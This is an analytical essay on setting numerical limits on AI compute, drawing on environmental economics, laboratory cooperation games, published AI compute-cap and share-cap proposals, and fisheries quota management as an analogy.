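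Sastry and colleagues describe a link between a model's compute and its general performance. This is the closest thing to a measured regularity, but it doesn't measure the harm from all models together. Delegated decisions lack even this kind of evidence. Nobody has shown that a country's people keep control of its institutions when AI makes 30% of the important decisions and lose it at 40%, or that control drops sharply at any other share.

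A cap could still be worth having without a damage curve, because people often act on risks they can't quantify. But its supporters would have no evidence for choosing 10²⁸ FLOP over 3 × 10²⁸, and companies that wanted the higher limit would know this.

### A limit or a price

A government that can't calculate the right total might prefer to tax compute and let companies decide how much to use. This would not avoid the problem. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), pointed out that a regulator needs the same information to name the right price as to name the right quantity. With perfect knowledge, both lead to the same result. They differ only when the regulator is unsure, and Weitzman, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived a formula for which one does better:

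Δ ≈ σ²B″ ÷ (2C″²) + σ² ÷ (2C″)

Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit. For pollution, σ² measures how wrong the regulator tends to be about the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as firms cut more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of cutting one more tonne changes, and it is normally negative because the first tonnes matter most. If B″ is larger in magnitude than C″, then Δ is negative and the limit is better.

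A limit suits harms that rise steeply near some level, because a small overshoot does a lot of damage. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. If every tonne of pollution does about the same damage, a regulator can charge firms for that damage and let them decide how much to emit.

To see the formula at work, suppose a regulator plans to cut pollution by 100 tonnes and expects the last tonne to cost firms £100, which is also what it is worth to the public. Each further tonne costs £2 more than the one before. The regulator could order the 100 tonnes or set a tax of £100 a tonne. Then costs turn out to be £10 a tonne higher than expected. Firms under the tax stop at 95 tonnes, where cutting another would cost more than paying. Firms under the limit still cut 100. The better choice depends on how quickly the benefit of one more tonne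 falls:

| | Benefit falls by £6 per tonne | Benefit falls by £0.50 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut, given the true costs | 98.75 tonnes | 96 tonnes |
| Loss to society under the tax (95 tonnes) | £56.25 | £1.25 |
| Loss to society under the limit (100 tonnes) | £6.25 | £20.00 |

With a typical error of £10, the formula gives the same answer: Δ is −£50 in the first case and +£18.75 in the second.

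Economists have mostly concluded that climate change resembles the second case. The damage comes from accumulated CO₂, and one year's emissions add little to the total, so an extra tonne this year does about as much harm as the tonne before. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, accept that the harm per extra tonne rises slowly with emissions, but argue that Weitzman's reasoning does not apply to a pollutant that accumulates. So the case for a carbon cap over a carbon tax is disputed, even though the damage curve is well studied.

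Whether a tax or a limit works better for AI probably depends on the harm. Job losses seem likely to grow fairly steadily with the amount of work AI does, which favours a tax, perhaps one that pays for income support. A limit may be better suited to the speed of AI development. Many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that regulators could no longer keep up beyond a certain pace. If such a pace exists, the damage would rise steeply around it. The interviews are evidence that experts worry about this, but they don't show that anyone has found the pace at which it would happen.

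Uncertainty about the benefits drops out of the formula because it hurts both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. This looks helpful for an AI regulator, who could be quite wrong about the overall level of harm and still choose the better method. The regulator would need to know only how the curve bends, though that too is unknown for AI.

Weitzman also considered regulators who are unsure of the slopes themselves, and thought many would prefer the "more conservative quantity mode" because it is better at preventing very bad mistakes. A price can go badly wrong when nobody knows how strongly firms will respond to it. This could happen in AI, where a company that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market might pay almost any tax and carry on. This is the best economic argument for capping compute instead of taxing it, but it doesn't show how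 large the cap should be.

Rivalry between countries may not much change the choice between prices and quantities. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that when several governments regulate strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each should still follow the original rule. That independence is doubtful for AI, since a breakthrough in chips or algorithms would change costs everywhere at once.

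### Cooperation when the danger point is unknown

A well-chosen limit is no use if participants ignore it. Economists have had groups play games for real money to test when people will hold back to avoid a shared disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had little effect on cooperation, but that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much effort they needed to prevent it.

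Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much of this second kind of uncertainty a group could tolerate. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, ten that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges, and then contributed in a single round.

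The threshold averaged 150 chips in all five versions of the game. In one version it was exactly 150. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range after everyone had contributed. Ten groups played each version:

| Threshold | Groups that contributed enough to be certain of safety | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
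| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but when the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered it.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a break of this kind. Once the group's total is within the range, each additional €1 chip lowers a player's risk of losing €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, a chip cuts that risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, and pays back €0.05, so the player gains by contributing. If the range is 20 chips wide, the cut is 5 percentage points and the chip is worth €0.80 in all. A self-interested player then keeps the euro, even though the chip would be worth €8 to the ten players together. The break-even width is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

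When everyone knows where the threshold is, fear of crossing it keeps the group cooperating. As Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is vague, somebody else has to enforce the agreement.

Real negotiations last longer than one round, and knowledge improves along the way. To reflect this, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and two sets of these groups received an unexpected warning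 in round six that narrowed the range.

If the threshold had been $120, 90% of the groups that knew it from the start would have reached it, compared with only 30% of those that stayed uncertain. The share was 40% among groups whose warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% among those whose warning narrowed it to $108–132. With ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower range reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although an equal split would have required just $22 from each member.

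Laboratory games played by students and university staff for a few dollars can't predict what the United States or China would do. But the pattern has recurred in several experiments, and AI looks like a bad case of it. In the 2014 game, groups already failed when the threshold could be about 7% above or below its average. For AI, nobody can place a danger point within a factor of ten, or be sure that one exists. The players in that game also knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an earlier experiment, found the effect particularly severe when players did not know the probabilities, and AI policymakers don't know them either.

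Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so warnings about a dangerous level of AI could produce some restraint. But governments could not rely on those warnings to keep everyone under a cap. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that an agreement without a known threshold needs penalties, and they give the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as a successful example.

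### Arbitrary numbers as focal points

Supporters of a cap can reply that a number is useful if everyone recognises it, whether or not it was derived scientifically. The economist Thomas Schelling described such focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They expected the other person to think of the same place and time, even though there was no right answer.

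By this reasoning, 10²⁸ FLOP might serve as well as any number scientists could derive. Speed limits are similar. No study proves that 50 kilometres an hour is safe and 51 is not, but a clear limit lets drivers know how fast they may drive and police know when to stop them.

The argument's weakness is that the two people in New York both want to meet, so neither gains by going somewhere else. A company under a compute cap may want everyone else to respect the limit while it quietly exceeds it, and a conspicuous number doesn't remove that incentive. In the 2025 experiment, every group had a number to aim for, because the players knew that the average of their proposals would count as the group's agreed target. The target may have helped, since the uncertain groups contributed $101 on average when the researchers' model of self-interested players predicted about $11, but most of those groups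 still fell short of $120.

The 2 °C limit in climate diplomacy has a similar history. Hurlstone and colleagues state that there is no scientific view that 2 °C is the threshold for dangerous climate change. The limit has succeeded as a focal point, since governments and companies measure their plans against it, but global emissions are still above 43 billion tonnes a year.

A focal point is more useful once there are penalties. If the penalty for breaking the cap outweighs the gain, a company mainly needs to know what the limit is, and inspectors in different countries need to agree on when someone has exceeded it. An arbitrary number is enough for both purposes, but it has to stand out from the alternatives, and there are too many round numbers for compute. Anyone who dislikes 10²⁸ can propose 10²⁹, which is just as natural a choice and ten times as large. Zero stands out more than any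 power of ten, which helps explain why campaigners prefer outright bans. For the share of decisions that AI makes, half is an obvious candidate, although nothing in particular happens to human influence at 50%.

### Starting from the current level

The present total is also an obvious choice, and many environmental limits started there. The Montreal Protocol's limit on CFCs, for example, started at each country's 1986 level. An AI cap could freeze compute at the current amount and leave any change until there is better evidence. Nobody would have to switch off a chip on the first day or work out a damage curve to set the number.

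The baseline date would matter much more than it did for CFCs. If total compute were doubling every year, a baseline set twelve months later would allow twice as much. Companies that expected a cap could also install as many chips as possible before the baseline was measured. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, avoided this by using 1986 as its baseline, and an AI cap should also use a past year.

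Freezing an activity also doesn't necessarily stop the harm from growing. If the world held its CO₂ emissions at the 2025 level, it would still use up the central estimate of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C in about three years, because the gas accumulates. Humans could likewise keep gradually losing influence even if total AI compute stayed constant. A freeze would be enough only if the harm depended on how fast compute was growing.

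A promise to revise the number later would be hard to keep. When climate scientists revise the carbon budget, they can show which term in the formula changed and by how much. An AI regulator would have no such formula, so every revision would reopen the original argument, with companies pressing for a higher cap. Until the number was revised, the first guess would stay in force, which Weitzman regarded as the real harm of choosing badly. Waiting for a clear warning is also risky. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early signs of a tipping point can be false or come too late for anyone to act on them.

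The British system offers a partial remedy. An independent committee gives public advice, and Parliament fixes each budget years in advance, when fewer people in office have an immediate interest in loosening it. The seventh budget became law about twelve years before it begins. AI changes too quickly for that much notice, but a cap could have a fixed review every year or two, with a list of the measurements that would justify a change. For a cap on the speed of development, the list might include how long regulators need to evaluate a new model and how often companies release one. The cap would come down if companies released models faster than regulators could evaluate them.

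## Writing the limit: what the proposals for AI compute would cap

"Compute cap" can mean three kinds of rule: a limit on the compute behind any one AI system, a limit on the total across a country or the world, or a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes into research. Only a limit on the total is an aggregate cap like the Montreal Protocol's. Most of the proposals aim to prevent a sudden catastrophe in which people lose control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Anyone who wants to limit diffuse harm therefore has to work out how each rule would affect it.

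### Ceilings on single systems

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits. The cap would apply to each system, anywhere in the world, rather than to the world's total compute. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) also recommends a "global compute cap" of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it describes as "around the size of ChatGPT".

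Miotti says little about why the limit should be 10²⁴. The draft treats compute as an imperfect proxy for what a system can do. Countries would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve. The draft makes no exceptions for particular uses and applies to armies as well as companies. It also bans human-level AI, however little compute that might need. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

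*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher. The total computation used to produce any output of an AI model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. No AI system had used 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote, so the first cap would not have affected existing models. Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but prefers it because inspectors can measure it. Governments could raise or lower both caps.

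Aguirre's counting rules are more careful than most. They count every computation that could have changed an output, whether it was used to prepare the data or to train, fine-tune or run the model. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training counts too. For example, if training took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the large model and 10²⁶ for the small one, the small model's count would be 7 × 10²⁶. A developer also could not stay under a threshold by splitting one training run into several stages, because the finished model's count would include the compute from every stage.

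The rules don't count discarded trials when a company trains several models and people choose which one to keep. A company could use 10²⁸ FLOP to train a hundred trial models of 10²⁶ each, keep the best and report only 10²⁶. That makes sense if the worry is how powerful the surviving model is, but a limit on total compute would need to count every trial.

The most detailed of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty led by the United States and China with four numerical limits:

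| Limit | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict post-training threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared facilities, open to inspection |

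Scher and colleagues chose the strict threshold mostly as a precaution. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. Models near the state of the art in August 2025 had used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴), and a threshold below that level leaves a safety margin in case algorithms improve. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold. Miotti's treaty would ban people from possessing or using such models. Scher and colleagues think this is no longer feasible because anyone can download many of them, so their agreement lets people keep using them and restricts only further training.

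The limit on chip clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could train a small model without permission, since 10²² FLOP would take about a week at full speed, but breaking the main rule at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years. The body that administers the agreement could make exceptions, even above the strict threshold, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it judged safe, but the United States or China could veto them.

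Scher and colleagues also fix a problem with FLOP as a unit. Chips can do arithmetic on long, precise numbers or on shorter, less precise ones, and each operation on shorter numbers takes less work. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, that would leave out a model trained entirely with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16-bit operations, also count the raw number of operations, and use whichever figure is higher. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers would count in full, even though each operation takes less work than a 16-bit one. Any cap on FLOP needs this kind of detail, whatever total it applies to.

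### How the total can grow under a ceiling

None of these ceilings limits total compute. If L is the ceiling on a training run, n is the number of runs in a year and I is the compute that goes into inference, then the most that the rule allows is:

total compute = n × L + I

The rule sets L, the limit on each training run, but does not limit n, the number of runs, or I, the compute used for inference. Under the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 training runs and 10²⁷ FLOP of inference add up to at most 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. With 10,000 runs and 10²⁹ FLOP of inference, the total can reach 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred times as much, even if every developer complies.

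The inference term is already large. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average exchange with a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion exchanges a day. Together, these figures imply 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, about twice the compute of the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would permit. The agreement they propose would let this daily use continue and grow as long as the chips stayed in monitored facilities.

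The number of runs can grow quickly too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If each used barely more than 10²⁶ FLOP, their combined training compute would rise twentyfold, from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while each model stayed far below Aguirre's ceiling. Aguirre's speed limit doesn't cap the total either, because it applies to one system of connected models. A company could run ten unconnected systems at full speed.

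Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for both kinds of limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but didn't limit how many tests a country could hold. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. The compute ceilings resemble the test ban. They suit a danger that comes from one very capable system, just as a limit on yield suits a worry about very large bombs.

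Limits on training do less against diffuse harm than against sudden catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also be an effective tool against mass unemployment, and this is partly right, since models that nobody has trained can't replace workers. But employers are still adopting existing models, and the agreement does not restrict inference because controls on it would need "more invasive measures". The agreement would probably slow job losses without capping them. Scher and colleagues concede that even for sudden catastrophe, limits on training are not enough once developers have a model that could cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, and that governments would then have to control inference as well.

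Aguirre is more doubtful about compute ceilings. *Keep the Future Human* says that a ceiling is unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the ceiling is quite low. Aguirre therefore relies on liability and licensing to address that danger. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm those systems did, even if nobody had been careless, and regulators would license the riskiest systems.

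### A cap on the total

Of these proposals, only AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts a number on a country's whole stock of compute. This long scenario, published in 2026 by a group that forecasts the course of AI, presents a policy called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, other countries join, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of slower and more open research. The group recommends the deal and does not predict that it will happen, but it tries to predict what would follow from it.

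In the scenario, the participating countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies need permits, and they want more than the cap allows, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

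Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, describe the plan differently, with countries "capping growth at one doubling per year" through a cap-and-trade system for compute. The two figures probably measure different things. The factor of four applies to the production of robots and chips, while the doubling seems to describe the economy, which in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. A treaty would have to be clear about which quantity it limits, because over three years a fourfold annual limit lets a total grow 64-fold, while a limit of one doubling a year lets it grow only eightfold.

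The fourfold rate is generous by recent standards. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work from the same group, projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, after growing about 2.25-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would bring the total to about 5.8 billion at the end of 2032. The scenario's cap for the United States alone is 5 billion, so it would hardly have restricted anyone on the old trend. The cap is restrictive in the scenario because AI systems and robots can build factories far faster than people do today.

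The cap covers chips regardless of use, so it limits training, research and inference together. It mostly exempts consumer hardware such as gaming computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would revisit this exemption only if production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double from its current level. Governments could then bring those chips under cap-and-trade, have manufacturers redesign them so they can't be used to train AI, or do both, capping ordinary chips while allowing unlimited sales of redesigned ones. This exemption is better than the Montreal Protocol's for feedstock because it includes a production level at which governments would reconsider it.

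Plan A is aimed mainly at sudden catastrophe. Its limits are meant to buy time for safety research and to keep countries from accumulating so much compute that a race would be even faster if the deal collapsed. They also slow the economic shock, but only slightly. In its supporters' own scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, despite a binding cap on total compute. People's incomes are protected instead by a dividend paid to every citizen, which is partly funded by permit revenue and amounts to $45,000 in 2032.

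The form of the limit is right for diffuse harm, but a lower number would do more. A cap that quadruples every year limits only how fast compute grows, so harms that depend on the level of AI use would keep increasing under it.

### Cap-and-trade for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a system that, judging by its name, is the closest of these proposals to an environmental cap. Unlike the others discussed here, they want to cut the electricity that AI uses and to help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. Their system would cover inference but not training, because they think a blanket cap on compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental" to research. It would also exempt companies below a certain size. Christoph's risk-weighted permits would instead cover training runs and leave out inference.

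A regulator would give each company free allowances of electrical power for inference, and companies could trade them or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi then prove that companies in such a market use less compute. In their model, a company picks the amount of compute x that makes this expression as large as possible:

−1 ÷ xᵏ − a × x

The first part stands for the model's errors, which shrink as the company uses more compute, and k says how fast they shrink. The second part is the bill, at a cost of a for each unit. Without permits, the best choice is:

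x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Now let permits trade at a price of b per unit. Each unit of compute costs the company an extra b, either because it has to buy a permit or because it gives up the chance to sell one. The best choice becomes:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Because b is greater than zero, the company uses less than it would without permits. For example, if k = 1 and a = 0.01, it would use 10 units without permits, but about 7.1 if b is also 0.01.

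The result is correct, but it doesn't show that the cap works, because the formula for x doesn't include the size of the cap. A company's allowance only determines whether it buys or sells. With an allowance of 5 units, the company in the example buys 2.1 more, and with an allowance of 100 it sells 92.9. If every company had 100, nobody would buy, the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to using 10 units. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this outcome by assuming a fixed, positive price.

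In a real market, the cap would determine the price of permits. If many identical companies each had an allowance of 5, they would bid against one another until permits cost 0.03, the price at which each wants exactly 5 units. The model also covers a single year and leaves out competition, so a company's gain from compute doesn't depend on what its rivals do. That is a large omission in an industry where companies fear falling behind.

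The way the regulator hands out allowances causes a more serious problem:

allowance = the company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company performs, and the benchmark is the power a FLOP should need. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise particular companies. A company that performs twice as many FLOP therefore gets twice the allowance. Bornstein and Bedi borrow this formula from carbon markets, where it discourages companies from moving abroad, but it sets no fixed total. They expect the benchmark to fall every year and total FLOP to fall with it. If chips become more efficient at the same rate, though, companies can perform just as many FLOP as before with a smaller allowance of power.

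The scheme is better described as an efficiency standard with trading. It could reduce the electricity a chatbot uses for each answer. That would ease one diffuse harm, the burden on electricity supplies, as long as the number of answers doesn't grow faster than the savings. The scheme would do little about job losses or the speed of AI development, and it isn't meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### Share caps inside companies

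In the second half of 2026, members of the AI Futures Project published two proposals to limit how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share used for capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster, by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a stronger agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

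Larsen and Dean deliberately define capabilities work broadly, as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training runs, and a company's own use of AI for these purposes. Without that last item, a company whose AI systems do much of its research could count that research as ordinary inference. The definition excludes serving customers, checking for misuse, and research that adds little to capabilities. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to draw, but argue that its exact position matters less than making sure that nobody can use exempt compute for large gains in capability.

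They illustrate the shift with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns fall slightly short of 100%, apparently because of rounding and because the original shows separately the customer conversations that the company later trains on.)

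A share cap does not stop research from growing. Imagine a company that has a million H100-equivalents in 2026, spends 64% of them on capabilities R&D, and doubles its stock every year. A 15% cap takes effect in 2027:

| Year | Total H100-equivalents | Capabilities R&D without a cap | Capabilities R&D under a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 640,000 | Cap not yet in force |
| 2027 | 2 million | 1,280,000 | 300,000 |
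| 2028 | 4 million | 2,560,000 | 600,000 |
| 2029 | 8 million | 5,120,000 | 1,200,000 |

Research compute falls by more than half in the first year, nearly recovers by 2028, and by 2029 is almost double its level before the cap. The rule keeps the company's research compute about two years behind, so in 2029 it has roughly as much as it would otherwise have had in 2027. Its models' capabilities won't necessarily be delayed by two years, since research also depends on people, AI labour and compute from earlier years.

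New companies weaken the rule further. If ten companies each put 15% of their compute into capabilities R&D and ten new companies of the same size do the same, the world's research compute doubles even though all twenty comply.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem with minimum shares. US companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including secret work on new models. The publication rule would spare auditors the hard question of whether a project counts as safety or capabilities research, because a company has little reason to develop a commercial advantage in work whose code and results its rivals can read. The proposal would allow limited exceptions to publication.

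They don't claim to know the right shares. The government would measure how capable the leading models were, for instance with an index that combines many tests, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow. Such an index would measure capability rather than harm. The same post describes a complete pause as the extreme case, in which companies use all their compute for customers. One alternative it gives is to let companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Another is to eventually limit risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has suggested a simpler split, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for R&D.

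Both share proposals are aimed at sudden catastrophe, and Lifland and colleagues say they focus on minimising existential risk. The proposals could worsen some diffuse harms. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents would go from using 380,000 to serve customers to using just over a million, and would presumably cut its prices to attract enough demand to use them. Cheaper AI would give employers more reason to replace staff and ministries more reason to automate decisions. The 70% minimum would strengthen this effect, because a company at the limit needs 14 chips serving customers for every chip on private research.

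However, the models those customers used would be less capable than without the cap, and might replace fewer people. Kokotajlo also sees wide use as a benefit. He argues in the interview that it would be much better for AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, since the danger is that a few companies will have far more powerful AI than everyone else. That is reasonable for someone who fears a takeover, but someone mainly worried about unemployment would want nearly the opposite.

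### What each kind of limit would stop

The differences are easiest to see by asking which rule would prevent a particular change. The table assumes that each limit is tight, so that companies are already at the maximum:

| Change | Ceiling on each training run | Cap on total compute | Share cap on capabilities R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer combines ten training runs into one, using the same compute | Prevents it | Allows it | Allows it |
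| A company moves chips from customers to research | Allows it | Allows it | Prevents it |
| Customers use twice as much AI, on new chips | Allows it | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Every company doubles its chips and keeps the same division between uses | Allows it, if no run gets bigger | Prevents it | Allows it |

No single rule prevents all four, so a drafter has to choose according to the harm or combine rules. Capping the total as well turns a share cap into an absolute limit. If the world's stock could not exceed 100 million H100-equivalents and every company kept capabilities R&D to 15% of its compute, that research could use at most 15 million, however many companies there were. This combination would limit the speed of AI development far better than either rule alone. Larsen and Dean's categories would also be a good starting point for a separate, fixed limit on research compute.

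Preventing job losses would require an absolute limit on inference, and none of these proposals contains one. The ceilings do not limit inference, the share caps encourage it, and Bornstein and Bedi's allowances increase as it grows. Plan A includes inference in its total, but sets that total at a level where nearly everyone in the scenario still loses their job. The omission is partly deliberate, because most of the benefits of AI come from inference and a government that capped it would be rationing a service its citizens use every day.

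## Keeping the limit from weakening as technology improves

A cap on compute loosens as algorithms improve, even if nobody breaks or amends the rule, because developers learn to do more with each FLOP. Fisheries regulators have faced a slower version of this problem for decades, and it affects limits on boats far more than limits on catch.

### Limits on boats and limits on fish

An input control limits the means people use, such as the number of fishing boats, the power of their engines or the days they may spend at sea. An output control limits the result. In fishing this is usually a total allowable catch, the tonnage of a species that all fleets together may take in a year.

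Input controls are easy to check, since an inspector can count the boats in a harbour, but crews keep buying better equipment. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the research project Sea Around Us, examined more than 50 studies of catching power. According to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years*, they found that devices such as GPS and echo-sounders had raised vessels' capacity to catch fish by an average of 2% a year. At that rate, a fleet's fishing power doubles every 35 years, so a regulator who wanted to keep it constant would have to retire half the boats in that time. In a University of British Columbia news release, Pauly complained that most scientists who propose fishing policies ignore this "technological creep".

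A catch limit doesn't have this weakness, because it caps the tonnes of fish caught, regardless of how the crew found them. The hard parts are working out how many tonnes the stock can bear and then getting governments to accept the answer.

### From a stock assessment to a quota

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic. Its scientists estimate the number of fish of each age from catch records, egg surveys and tagged fish. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) puts the spawning stock, the fish old enough to breed, at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025. It compares this with two reference levels. The lower, 3.07 million tonnes, is the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish. The upper, 4.12 million tonnes, adds a margin for error in the estimates.

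When the stock is above the upper level, fleets can fish at a target rate of 0.191, which removes about 17% of the fish in the main age groups each year if nothing else kills them. Below that level, the usual rule reduces the rate in proportion:

fishing rate = target rate × spawning stock ÷ upper level = 0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 = 0.127

At that rate, the 2026 catch would have been 299,010 tonnes. But the stock had fallen below even the lower level, so ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, which would give the stock a 50% chance of being back above that level in 2027.

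The United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands set the total catch for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes anyway (UK government, *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations*, 2025). That was about 60% less than the estimated catch of the year before, but over 70% more than the advice. The four governments used the figure from the usual rule, without the extra caution for a depleted stock.

Mackerel catches have exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39% since 2010, and ICES's records suggest that the main cause was high government quotas rather than crews exceeding them. In every year from 2019 to 2024, the total catch was above the advice but below the sum of the quotas that governments had declared. In 2024, ICES advised at most 739,386 tonnes, governments declared quotas totalling 990,582 and crews caught 897,701. The quotas were too high because the governments couldn't agree on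 how to share a lower total. According to Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), the spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to 3 million in 2025.

ICES has since doubled its advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), the chair of a Scottish industry group says the improvement "vindicates" the higher quota for 2026. This argument is weak because the advice rose mainly due to young fish. There turned out to be about twice as many fish over two years old, and ICES had warned in 2025 that its forecast depended on assumptions about those age groups. The new advice is also 11% below the expected 2026 catch of nearly 400,000 tonnes, which is more than double the original advice for that year.

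### What catch quotas have achieved

The best-known evidence for quotas comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008), which covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. Of these, 121 used catch shares, a system in which each fisher, community or cooperative owns a fixed share of the total allowable catch. A fishery counted as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its record high. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, and the proportion among those with catch shares was about half that among the others.

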